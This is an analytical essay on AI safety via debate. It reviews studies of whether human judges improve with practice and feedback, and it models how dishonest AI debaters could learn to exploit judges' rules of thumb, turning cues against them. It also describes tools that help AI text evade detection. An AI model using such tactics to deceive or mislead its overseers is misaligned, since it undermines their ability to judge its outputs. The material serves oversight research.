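Daniel Kahneman documented errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions were impressively good. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have enough opportunity to learn them, including good feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise develops only under specifiable conditions.

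Some nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how they knew. The infection produces early signs, and an experienced nurse has seen enough sick babies to learn them. Share prices give the public no such signs because they already reflect any useful information available, so an experienced trader may have strong intuitions but no skill.

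Whether the two conditions hold can also vary within one field. In an earlier study by Tetlock, experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task was impossible because history is too complex. The later tournament covered events on which forecasters could be scored within a few years, and training and practice helped.

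Kahneman and Klein also cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise in livestock judges, chess masters and test pilots, but poor performance in stockbrokers, personnel selectors and court judges. The result for court judges is discouraging because, of all these jobs, theirs is the most like judging a debate. But expertise usually covers only part of a job. Auditors may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Similarly, a debate judge could become excellent at checking quotations and remain easy to mislead with statistics.

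People cannot tell by introspection which of their intuitions reflect skill. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he and his colleagues still felt that they understood each new candidate. Confidence often depends on how coherent a story is, even when the evidence for it is weak or redundant. A skilled debater can supply a coherent story, so a judge who feels more certain after fifty debates may not have improved.

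A judge can also gain accuracy just by being more consistent. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality test results. He then built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because people often judge the same information differently on different occasions. An AI judge that learned to imitate a person's verdicts might outperform that person for the same reason, despite inheriting their biases.

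The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if it gives accurate and reliable feedback, and "wicked" if feedback is missing or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015) quotes his example of a meteorologist, who soon finds out whether each forecast was right. Hogarth contrasts her with an emergency room physician, whose environment is wicked. Kahneman and Klein repeat a worse case, that of an early twentieth-century physician who was proud of his ability to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his intuitions by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them. His predictions kept coming true, so experience could only make him more confident.

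*Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019) quotes a later paper that distinguishes kind from wicked environments by comparing the setting where people acquire information with the setting where they apply it. An environment is wicked if the two don't match. People can therefore get perfect feedback in a course and still learn the wrong lessons for the job that follows.

### Is debate a kind environment?

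Debate is partly an attempt to create valid cues. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, honest and dishonest debaters will leave different traces in the transcript, such as a contradiction or an objection that nobody can answer. A judge can learn to look for these traces, but training won't help if skilled liars don't leave them.

Irving and Askell propose starting with simple questions that experimenters can verify but the judge can't, so that experimenters can give the judge feedback. That would be a kind environment. The feedback could also be better than in most lie detection studies, because an experimenter can show the judge the full text and point out the exact false statement, which would teach the judge what to check next time.

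But judges need a lot of feedback to know whether they are improving. If a judge's true accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, a researcher would need about 1,250 debates from before the improvement and 1,250 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. At 15 minutes each, that is 625 hours of reading. The forecasting researchers could detect small effects because they pooled results from hundreds of people. A debate programme would have to do the same, since a single judge's record is too short to show whether a new habit helps.

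When nobody knows the answer, the judge is in a similar position to the typhoid physician. If the judge favours confident debaters, those debaters will keep winning. Their wins will seem to confirm that confident debaters are usually right, although the only evidence is the judge's own verdicts.

An opponent who adapts also makes the environment less regular, but people can still become skilled. Kahneman and Klein count chess and poker as environments where people can develop real expertise, even though players of both games adapt to each other. The rules stay the same, so a good chess move doesn't become bad because the opponent has seen it before. But a poker player's nervous habit stops being useful to opponents once the player learns to hide it. A judge who has noticed that liars take longer to write could lose that clue in the same way, while checking whether a debater has left out part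 of a quotation should keep working.

Irving and Askell give an example of a cue that would fail in this way. In one of their games, two people see a picture of a cat or a dog, and one of them lies about it to a judge who can't see it. The judge can ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is easy for the honest player but hard for a human liar, who has to invent them. A judge who practised on this game would soon have an excellent record, but the trick would probably fail against an AI debater that can lie fluently at any speed. Irving and Askell also warn that human debaters may be poor liars because they dislike lying or have had little practice, so a judge who trains against them could seem ready for AI debaters long before being ready.

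### What to expect from debate judges

If debate judges respond to training as forecasters and people trained to detect lies do, a short course should improve their accuracy by a few percentage points. They should gain more from learning how to check the content of an argument than from being told only whether they were right. The gains should be larger when the judge has something to check, such as a quoted passage, and smaller in consultancy, where no opponent shows the judge where to look.

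Practice without feedback should affect judges' confidence more than their accuracy. In consultancy, it may also make them more suspicious, so researchers should report judges' accuracy separately for cases where the expert argued for the right answer and cases where the expert argued for the wrong one. Otherwise, if the test includes more wrong answers than right ones, a judge who has only started to reject more answers could appear to have improved.

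When judges meet new debaters, they should keep most of any gain that came from better checking skills but lose much of any gain that came from knowing the old debaters' habits. Researchers can't distinguish these two kinds of gain if they train and test judges with the same debaters. Testing judges on an unfamiliar subject would address Irving and Askell's question about transfer, and the research on other professions suggests the results will be uneven.

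Whether superjudges exist is a separate question. The people who do best in one set of debates will still be ahead in the next if judging is like forecasting, but will fall back towards the average if it is like lie detection. We can't tell which from a single ranking, because some judges will score well by luck. If twenty judges each had a 70% chance of being right and each judged fifty debates, the top scorer would usually get a little over 80%.

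## Do people who judge AI debates improve with practice and feedback?

The best evidence about practised judges comes from New York University, where Michael and colleagues had the same people judge debates for months and told them the right answer every time. The judges did well, but it's unclear how much the practice and feedback helped, because every judge got feedback and the researchers didn't report whether accuracy rose with experience.

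### Months of judging, with the answer after every debate

The nineteen participants were twelve undergraduates on the university's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation. They served as both debaters and judges, so they could learn to spot dishonest arguments by writing them as well as by being fooled by them.

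Between February and August 2023 they completed 413 sessions: 154 debates between people, 96 consultancies with a human expert, 87 debates between copies of GPT-4 and 76 consultancies with GPT-4. All the judges were human. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, and debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 characters of quotation. Consultants had twice as much space, so that judges in both formats could see the same amount of argument per round.

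The scoring rule heavily penalizes judges for misplaced confidence. A judge who gives the right answer only a 1% chance scores −6.64, while another round of debate deducts only 0.05. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure should request another round if it is likely to raise that figure to 92%. The researchers ranked judges by average score on a leaderboard, with separate leaderboards for debaters arguing for right and wrong answers. Everyone earned an hourly wage regardless of score.

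Michael and colleagues gave feedback after every session because they wanted to know how well debate works between skilled players. Claims about what debate rewards are usually about play at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy, and beginners may be far from it. The researchers could run only a limited number of debates, so they used feedback to get closer to equilibrium sooner. They assumed feedback would help and did not set out to test whether it did.

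The judges' instructions also left them a lot to learn. In the original 2018 proposal, a judge should rule against any debater caught lying. The New York judges instead had to estimate which answer the question's author had marked as correct, so they needed a sense of how debaters behave and how good they are. Michael and colleagues expect this sense to become more valuable over time, because judges who know that the debaters are good can settle more questions by trusting claims that nobody refutes.

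### How well the practised judges did

The judges were right in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the human consultancies. With GPT-4, they were right in 78% of the debates and 80% of the consultancies. The difference between human debate and human consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and one more correct judgment in a human consultancy would have raised the p-value to about 0.07.

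Even a perfect judge would probably not have scored 100%, because debaters who had read the stories thought some of the official answers were disputable or wrong. Michael and colleagues used the debaters' ratings to estimate a ceiling of about 92.5%, which left 8.5 percentage points for better judging and better debating combined.

The two best judges made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them, and each judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. If every judge had an 84% chance of being right in each debate, two judges chosen in advance would get all 36 right only about once in 500 attempts. But the researchers picked out these two after seeing the scores, so luck may explain part of their record.

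A statistical model in the study's appendix, which estimates each judge's skill from all their sessions, gives a better idea of how much the judges differed. It estimates that a typical judge would be right in about 86% of human debates, a judge one standard deviation better in 90%, and a judge one standard deviation worse in 79%. The differences are modest, and they could reflect talent, effort or earlier practice.

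The estimated differences were much larger in consultancies with GPT-4, where the same calculation gives 97% for the better judge and 52% for the worse one. GPT-4 had weaknesses that a judge could learn to exploit, and some judges may have found them sooner than others. The estimate is rough because there were only 76 of these sessions, about four per participant.

In all four kinds of session, judges were too confident when they were more than 90% sure. At lower levels of confidence, they were too cautious in human debates and too confident in human consultancies. The overconfidence should have been easy to learn from, because the scoring rule penalized it heavily. For example, a judge who says 99% but is right only 88% of the time averages −0.81, while one who says 88% averages −0.53. The judges' average score in human debates, including the penalty for extra rounds, was −0.89. In the other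 three kinds of session it was between −1.16 and −1.24, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by saying 50% at the start and stopping. Overconfidence remained in the results as a whole despite the feedback, though it may have shrunk between February and August.

### Which mistakes could feedback correct?

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. The percentages they report correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies. A wrong verdict could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

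| What the judge did | Mistaken debates | Mistaken consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% | 20% |
| Followed a false intuition that the dishonest side played to | 29% | 24% |
| Stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Relied on superficial features of the honest debater's behaviour | 13% | 8% |
| Stopped immediately after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
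| Gave in to rhetoric and style | 8% | 8% |
| Failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

Practice could plausibly reduce most of these errors, but being told the correct answer is a poor way to learn about some of them. For example, a judge who stops after one round at 90% confidence will be right nine times out of ten if that confidence is justified. Each correct verdict will seem to confirm that one round was enough, and the wrong one will look like bad luck. To learn that stopping early was a mistake, the judge would have to know what another round would have revealed, which the correct answer alone doesn't show.

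A rule can fix this problem without judges having to learn. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring judges to wait at least one more round after the opening statements or after changing their minds. An interface that enforced this would work from a judge's first debate.

Other causes were beyond the judge's control. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story, and in 21% the debaters didn't respond to each other properly. In three debates (13%), the question was faulty. A judge who learns to give the verdict marked correct on a faulty question learns about the people who write questions, which is of little use elsewhere.

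### Why a good score is not a learning curve

Measuring learning would at least require comparing a judge's early debates with their later ones. Michael and colleagues released their data, so others can make this comparison, but too much else changed over the course of the project for the result to be clear. The debaters also got feedback and practice, which could offset any improvement in the judges. People joined and left the project between spring and summer, some worked much faster than others, and the stories varied.

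There are also too few debates to reliably detect a small improvement. If a researcher split the 154 human debates into an early half and a late half, the judges' true accuracy would have to rise from about 76% to 92%, close to the estimated ceiling, to give an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. The training effects in the last section were mostly a few percentage points, which would probably go unnoticed here.

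There was also no group of judges who practised without feedback, so even a clear improvement could have come from familiarity with the format, discussions with colleagues or seeing the answers.

### Which format benefited from the timing?

Practice may also have distorted the study's main result. Debates began in February, but the researchers developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 to their platform in July. By the time judges met their first consultant, many had been judging debates for months.

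A simple model helps to work out the direction of the bias. Suppose each earlier session of any kind adds g percentage points to a judge's accuracy, because the judge gets used to the stories, the quotations and the scoring. Each earlier session in the same format adds a further h points. If a judge sees N debates and then M consultancies, and D is the lead that debate would have between judges with equal practice, the observed lead is

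D − g(N + M)/2 + h(N − M)/2

The middle term is there because every consultancy comes after all the debates, so judges bring more general experience to consultancies. The last term is there because judges get more practice at debates than at consultancies. With debates and consultancies in the study's ratio of 154 to 96, the last term is larger than the middle term only if h is more than 4.3 times g. Otherwise, practice makes debate look less useful than it is. For example, if all nineteen participants had judged equally often, the average judge would have had about eight debates and five consultancies. For a judge with those numbers, if g and h are both half a point, a true lead of 12.5 points would appear as a lead of 10.

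The group feedback sessions probably had a similar effect. By the time they became regular, the participants already had plenty of experience with human debates, so the sessions mostly covered consultancy and the AI debaters. Judges therefore got more coaching for the later formats.

But the model leaves out two things that favour debate. People often learn most in their first few attempts at a task, and beginners' attempts probably made up a larger share of the consultancies than of the debates. The consultants had also had months of practice at arguing for wrong answers. Michael and colleagues argue that more skilled experts make consultancy less accurate, because no opponent is there to expose them. If so, a consultant in June may have been harder to catch than they would have been in February.

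The judges' own practice probably hid part of debate's advantage, while the consultants' practice exaggerated it. The study can't show which effect was larger. It did test whether the result depended on who was judging, using the model that estimates each judge's skill, and debate's lead remained barely significant (p = 0.0487). But that test treats a judge's skill as constant, so it can account for better judges handling more of the debates, but not for everyone having improved by July.

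### Judges who practised without feedback

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) instead gave judges no feedback on whether their verdicts were right after an initial training phase. These judges also assessed debates about science fiction stories they hadn't read, but all the debaters were AI models. The researchers withheld the answers "to reduce learning effects", which would have interfered with their comparison of debate and consultancy.

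They recruited 30 people through an annotation company and kept the 21 who agreed most often with the other judges and explained their verdicts best, deliberately ignoring whether those verdicts were correct. An overseer could therefore select judges the same way for questions that nobody can answer yet. But if most of the candidates share a bias, the one who doesn't will disagree with the others most often and may be the first one dropped.

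The main experiment produced 953 judgments on 47 questions. Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Judges who could question the debaters between rounds did no better than judges who read a finished transcript. This surprised the researchers, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is unclear. Judges may need feedback to learn to ask good questions, or the debaters may already have been covering the important points.

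Before the main experiment, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller ones over five weeks and collected 2,362 judgments, or more than 100 for each of the 21 judges. Accuracy on finished debate transcripts was between 86% and 92% in every experiment, including the main one. Practice without feedback may still have had an effect, because the researchers changed the debater models, prompts, word limits and questions along the way, and any of these changes could have hidden an improvement or a decline. The scores were also close to the 89% that people reached on a similar set of questions with the full story in front of them, so there wasn't much room to improve.

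Comparing the two studies doesn't reveal the value of feedback either. Khan and colleagues' first small experiment used the same version of GPT-4 as the New York study, without extra optimisation. Its judges were right at least 86% of the time, compared with 78% for the New York judges, who had more feedback. Feedback is unlikely to have made the New York judges worse. Khan and colleagues selected their questions more strictly, used different prompts and fixed every debate at three rounds, so no judge could stop after one. These differences can easily outweigh the effect of feedback.

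The mistakes also suggest that judges had limited room to improve. In 67% of the debates they judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In 25%, judges had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence, compared with 38% of the wrongly judged New York debates, in which they missed a clear argument. The error categories differed slightly between the two studies, but in both, many wrong verdicts began with a weak case for the right answer.

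Khan and colleagues found a larger improvement by combining judges, which didn't require anyone to learn. When they added up the confidence that up to six people had placed in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The researchers don't know how much of the gain came from cancelling out judges' mistakes and how much from evening out good and bad performances by the debaters. Still, anyone with money for more judging time has reason to compare training judges with hiring more of them per question.

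### Does experience protect judges from manipulation?

A judge could become more accurate on ordinary debates but remain just as easy to manipulate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University asked 369 people to each judge one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side argued manipulatively, by relying on an early framing of the case, writing at unnecessary length, or using fallacies or professional jargon. The manipulative side had the right answer in half of these debates.

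People chose the side that spoke first 67% of the time when it used manipulative rhetoric, and 50% of the time when its opponent did. The estimated effect is half of this difference, a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulative side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated effects of the four styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

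Two details make the size of the effect uncertain. The researchers had kept only debates in which the rhetoric changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the figure describes rhetoric chosen because it seemed to work. Also, among the 72 people who read a debate without manipulation, 71% chose the first speaker, and other people's verdicts differed from theirs only when the second speaker used the rhetoric. With so few people in that group, this may be chance.

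Accuracy did not increase with participants' self-reported experience of judging or taking part in debates, or with their familiarity with detective stories or the particular bias in the debate. People who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for people who didn't, although this was one of many comparisons and only just significant (p = 0.048).

Knowing a bias by name offered no visible protection against it. The estimated odds of choosing the manipulative side did not change with familiarity (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.14). The interval appears to be for a one-point difference on a seven-point scale. If so, moving from the bottom of the scale to the top could still roughly halve or double the odds, so the result rules out complete protection but not a moderate benefit.

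People with moderate experience of judging also chose the manipulative side more often than people with little or a lot (p = 0.077). This could happen if judges learn simple rules early and the limits of those rules only later. But the evidence is very weak. If the researchers had tested for both a straight-line and a curved relationship with each of the four kinds of experience, and these eight tests were independent, there would be a 47% chance of at least one p-value this low even if no relationship existed.

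People's verdicts were more clearly associated with whether they noticed the manipulation. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they were right about the culprit about as often as everyone else (52% versus 51%). A judge who stops trusting a manipulative speaker will avoid some wrong answers and reject some right ones, because honest debaters can use jargon too. Participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

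People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for people who gave other reasons. Most of this difference came from one story about a stolen necklace, in which heel marks pointed to the culprit. In that story, 85% of those who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. In a story about a missing quarterback, those who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. A judge who learned from the necklace story to look for physical clues would therefore have learned a rule that helps in some cases but not in others.

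These findings are discouraging for anyone who hopes to recruit good judges by their experience. They are much weaker evidence about whether practice helps, because Liu and colleagues compared different people and did not follow anyone over time. People who say they are experienced may differ from others in many ways, including how highly they rate themselves. Their experience may also have been the wrong kind. Judges in competitive debating decide who argued better and rarely find out who was right, so they could judge for years without the feedback that the New York judges got after every session.

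Skill may also have made little difference in these debates. Overall accuracy was about 52%, close to guessing, and in one story only 29% of the people who explained their verdicts had chosen the right side. Every participant had one short practice debate, followed by an explanation of how to compare the two sides' evidence, so the study can't show whether this training helped.

### An experiment that would measure learning

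A randomised experiment could measure the effect of feedback. Researchers would randomly assign half of the judges to see the correct answer after each debate. The other half would judge the same debates for the same pay but never see the answers. This second group would serve as a control and would also represent judges of questions that nobody can answer yet, who can't be shown the correct answers either.

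The debaters would have to stay the same throughout the experiment. The simplest way to ensure this is to have judges read finished transcripts from the same debaters. Khan and colleagues found that questioning the debaters didn't improve accuracy, which suggests that little would be lost by leaving it out. However, judges who only read transcripts can't practise demanding a full quotation, so a second version of the experiment could let judges question AI debaters whose weights and prompts never change.

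Each judge should read the debates in a different random order, so that every transcript comes early for some judges and late for others. Otherwise, an easy batch in the final week could be mistaken for learning. The speaking order within a debate should vary as well. In the Brown study, people were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers used only four stories and kept the same speaking order in every debate about a given story. The gap, which they describe as an effect of position, may therefore have arisen because the honest side spoke second in debates about the two hardest stories.

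After perhaps 60 practice debates, both groups would judge 40 more without feedback. If the feedback group did better on these 40, the difference would be the effect of feedback. Any improvement in both groups would come from practice alone. Half of the 40 debates could feature unfamiliar debaters to check whether any improvement carries over to them.

The experiment would need more judges than either of the earlier studies that used the same people repeatedly. If the judges are right about 84% of the time and differ from one another as much as the model of the New York judges implies, researchers would need about 45 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect. With only the 21 judges that Khan and colleagues kept, the experiment could reliably detect only an effect of about ten points, which is more than the New York judges had left to gain. Ninety judges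 with 100 debates each would make 9,000 judgments, which would take 1,500 hours at ten minutes per debate. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgments and report more than a thousand hours of judging time, so the experiment would be larger than theirs but still feasible.

Harder debates would leave more room for improvement but require more people. If untrained judges were right only 70% of the time, the same calculation gives about 90 judges per group. Suitable questions are also limited. Khan and colleagues found only 200 in their collection, because a judge who has read one debate about a story already knows part of the plot. At 100 debates per judge, that is enough for one experiment of this kind, but the same judges couldn't take part in many more.

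A third group could receive fuller feedback, including the whole passage that a misleading quotation came from and the point where the judge should have asked for it. Research on lie detection suggests that judges would learn more from this than from the correct answer alone. Judges who stop too early could also see what the next round would have contained.

Judges in different groups should not talk to each other. The New York participants discussed their mistakes together, which was a sensible way to improve their judging, but in a randomised experiment such discussions would pass feedback to judges who weren't supposed to get it. The researchers should also avoid dropping weak judges once the experiment has started. If more people quit or fail a quality check in one group than in the other, the judges who remain in each group may differ for reasons unrelated to what they learned.

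## How can a judge's learned rules of thumb be exploited?

An experiment that gives judges feedback while the debaters stay the same would show whether judges learn, but not whether what they learn is safe to use. Once debaters train on a judge's verdicts, a rule of thumb that earlier made the judge more accurate can make the judge less accurate than chance.

### How a useful cue turns against the judge

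Suppose a judge who sees the correct answer after each debate notices that dishonest debaters tend to quote less than honest ones, and starts voting against debaters who quote little. Because the verdicts are also the debaters' rewards, dishonest debaters who quote more win more often, so training teaches them to quote more. Eventually they quote as much as honest debaters, and may even quote more. A judge who no longer gets feedback, or who hasn't noticed the change, keeps voting by the old rule.

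Some numbers make the size of the effect clearer. Liars show the cue in 60% of debates and honest debaters in 20%, independently of each other. If only one debater shows it, the judge votes against that debater, and otherwise the judge tosses a coin. Only the liar shows the cue in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of debates, and the judge gets these right. Only the honest debater shows it in 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%, and the judge gets these wrong. The judge is right in half of the remaining 44%, which makes 70% overall. More generally, if liars show the cue with probability a and honest debaters with probability b, the judge's accuracy is

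a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + (a − b)/2

The cue therefore helps only while a is larger than b.

| Situation | Liars showing the cue | Honest debaters showing it | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge learns the cue | 60% | 20% | 70% |
| Only the liars adapt | 5% | 20% | 42.5% |
| Both sides adapt | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| The liars adapt and also make honest debaters seem to show the cue | 5% | 40% | 32.5% |

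A dishonest debater might make an honest one seem to show a sign that the judge has learned to count against debaters. The New York judges had a habit of ruling against debaters caught lying, and Michael and colleagues report that they sometimes gave the wrong verdict because the dishonest debater had convinced them that the honest one had lied.

Honest debaters have as much reason to drop the cue as liars do, because showing it lowers either debater's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, whatever the opponent does. Liars start out showing the cue more often, and if both sides learn in the same way and at the same speed, they never end up showing it less often than their opponents. The judge's accuracy then falls towards 50% but not below it. The cue can reverse only if honest debaters find it harder to drop. For example, an honest debater may quote little because only one line of the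 story matters, while a liar can pad a speech with any lines that sound relevant.

The judge at first does 20 points better than a coin toss. When its accuracy falls to 42.5%, it does only 7.5 points worse than a coin toss, but that is low enough for training to reward lying.

Real judges also look at evidence, which limits the damage. Suppose a judge settles 70% of debates on the evidence, with 95% accuracy, and uses the cue only for the rest. The judge's overall accuracy is 87.5% while the cue works and about 79% after it reverses, compared with 81.5% for a judge who never learned the cue. Training would still reward honesty overall, but it would reward lying in debates that the evidence doesn't settle.

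### What continued feedback would change

A judge who keeps seeing the correct answers can notice the reversal, though it may take a while. Suppose the judge keeps a tally and has used the cue for 50 debates before the liars adapt. The cue has singled out one debater in 28 of them, correctly in 24 and wrongly in 4, so its correct calls lead its wrong ones by 20. After the liars adapt, the cue singles out one debater in an average of 23 of every 100 debates, correctly in 4 and wrongly in 19. The lead then shrinks by an average of 0.15 per debate and takes about 133 debates to disappear. By then, the judge has lost as many correct verdicts by using the cue as it had gained.

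Giving more weight to recent debates would help. If the judge looked only at the last ten debates in which the cue had singled somebody out, then after about 26 new debates, most of those ten would usually count against the cue. But ten cases is a very small sample, so the judge would also often abandon weaker cues that still worked.

A judge who has noticed the reversal can ignore the cue and return to 50% accuracy, or reverse the rule and vote for the debater who shows the cue, which gives 57.5%. However, the new rule rewards debaters for showing the cue, so the liars start using it again. This can continue until both sides show the cue equally often, at which point no rule that uses it can do better than chance. Feedback can shorten the time a judge spends being wrong, but it can't preserve the value of a cue that debaters can freely add or drop.

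Something similar has happened to people who try to recognise AI-written text. In March and April 2024, researchers pointed out that ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of almost 1.3 million scientific papers and found that these words became less common soon afterwards. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours, continued to become more common. Geng and Trotta had pointed that word out too, but in a paper that attracted less attention, and it is too ordinary to arouse suspicion. They think authors kept using AI but avoided the words that had become known as signs of it. The decline began before the release of a new ChatGPT model in May 2024, which other researchers gave as the cause. A reader who looks for "delve" will now find less of it, but the counts can't show whether the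 word has become a sign of a human author.

Debaters can also evade a judge's rules deliberately. Wikipedia volunteers compiled a detailed list of signs of AI writing, and Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026) describes a plugin called Humanizer that uses the list to tell an AI model what to avoid. Dishonest debaters could likewise use a written guide for judges to learn what to avoid.

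### Sorting the New York judges' advice

The advice from the New York feedback sessions includes both surface cues and checking skills, and the most useful way to tell them apart is to ask what a better liar could do in response to each piece of advice.

| Advice to judges | Kind of advice | A better liar's response |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect GPT-4 of lying if it quotes very little | Surface cue | Add more quotations |
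| Don't believe someone just because they engage with your questions | Warning against a surface cue | None, since being agreeable no longer helps |
| Ask for the text around a quotation | Checking skill | Quote only passages with harmless surroundings |
| Ask for lines from parts of the story that the consultant hasn't covered | Checking skill | Hope that the judge misses the important passage |
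| Describe your best case for the other answer and ask for evidence against it | Checking skill | Prepare a reply to the obvious case |
| Ask GPT-4 to summarise the whole story, or ask about the other answer | Checking skill that relies on a weakness | Give a slanted summary |

The checking skills worked largely because the debate platform marked every verbatim quotation. A consultant could quote a misleading passage but couldn't pass off an invented one as verified. If the judge asked for particular lines, a dishonest consultant had to supply them or visibly avoid doing so.

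These skills have limits too. The advice was to ask for lines that seemed likely to be interesting, or even to pick them at random. Suppose one 500-character passage would expose the lie in a 27,700-character story. If the judge asks for two random 250-character blocks in each of four rounds, the chance that at least one overlaps the passage is only about 20%. The judge therefore has to work out where the evidence is likely to be, and practice probably helps most with that.

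Asking for a summary worked for a different reason. GPT-4 had learned to be helpful and honest, so when it argued for a wrong answer, its summary might give away the right one. The summary is evidence only because of this flaw in the debater. Rewarding GPT-4 for winning would teach it to write a slanted summary, so the trick probably wouldn't work for long.

The debaters were learning from the same sessions. Dishonest consultants heard that they could deny that the story contained any evidence for the other answer, and that it helped to seem cooperative when the judge grew suspicious. Judges heard that they shouldn't trust a consultant for being cooperative. Everyone was also advised to hide their frustration, which would remove the cue in "The Cool War", where the exasperated debater happened to be the honest one.

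### Liars who give themselves away

Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4, as the consultant, argued for the wrong answer, and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants were much better at lying, and deceived judges in 40% of the sessions where they argued for the wrong answer.

Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's clumsy lies gave judges strong evidence, while an honest GPT-4 left them wondering whether they had missed a lie. But judges also seem to have been more suspicious of GPT-4 overall. If half of each kind of consultant were dishonest, judges would reject GPT-4's answer in about 56% of sessions and the human consultant's in about 36%. Extra suspicion also makes judges reject honest consultants more often, which is why overall accuracy was only six points higher with GPT-4. With only about 38 sessions of each kind, the difference between 87%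 and 74% could also be due to chance.

A judge who practised only on GPT-4 might conclude that liars usually give themselves away, and so come to trust any consultant who doesn't. To see what this could cost, suppose that the liars in practice sessions make an obvious slip 80% of the time, and honest consultants never do. Half of the consultants are honest, so one who makes no slip is honest with probability

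1 / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 83%

The judge then meets better liars, who slip only 20% of the time. A consultant who doesn't slip is now honest with probability 1 / (1 + 0.8), or about 56%, but the judge still says 83%. Under the New York scoring rule, without the penalty for extra rounds, the judge would average about −1.3 in sessions without a slip, which is worse than the −1 for always saying 50%. A slip still proves that the consultant is lying, since honest consultants never slip, but the judge overestimates how strongly the absence of a slip indicates honesty.

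### Novices have exploitable habits too

Inexperienced judges already have their own rules of thumb, so a cue learned through feedback may replace something worse. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) report six experiments in which 4,600 people read personal profiles from job, dating and holiday rental sites and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one. In the three main experiments, people were right 50 to 52% of the time.

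The readers agreed with one another more often than chance would explain, so they weren't guessing at random. They tended to attribute profiles with long words or grammatical errors to AI, although both were more common in profiles written by people. They also saw mentions of family as a sign of a human author, although these were no more common in human profiles. Some of their cues were sound, such as nonsensical or repetitive text. A simple rule that used only those two cues, with other readers judging whether they were present, was right 59% of the time, so the bad cues were cancelling out the good ones.

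Jakesch and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict people's guesses. The models were right only about 58% of the time, but the researchers could still use them to choose convincing AI profiles. They generated many AI profiles, picked out the fifth that the models rated most likely to seem human, and showed a sample of these to new participants. People rated 66% of the selected AI profiles as human, compared with 52% of the profiles that people had written.

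The formula from the worked example also applies to these figures, with "seems AI-written" as the cue. The selected AI profiles gave this impression 34.3% of the time and the human ones 48.3%. A judge who relied on it to pick the human author from a pair, as the judge in the example relied on the cue, would be right only 43% of the time. That is almost the same as the 42.5% in the example after the liars adapt, although the new participants had learned no cues from feedback. They had also never judged a profile in the main experiments, so replacing one judge with another would not protect against habits that most people share.

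### When feedback removes a bad habit

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested whether feedback corrects such habits. The researchers showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was human. Like a debate judge, each reader had to choose between two options. People were randomly assigned to see the answer after every pair or to learn their results only at the end. Those who saw the answer after every pair improved as they went along and were right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the others.

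Participants often assumed that whichever text was easier to read was the human one, but feedback made them rely on this assumption less. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times as high when the assumption was true as when it was false, compared with 3.4 times with feedback. Participants without feedback were also least accurate when they felt most certain, a problem that feedback largely solved.

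Jakesch and colleagues had also tried feedback in their experiment with job profiles, but it had no effect. Their participants saw only 12 profiles, one at a time, whereas the Czech participants saw about 20 pairs and could compare a human text with an AI text directly after each answer. The experiments also used different AI models and kinds of text, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. The AI did not adapt to what readers were learning in either experiment.

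### Experienced readers and disguised text

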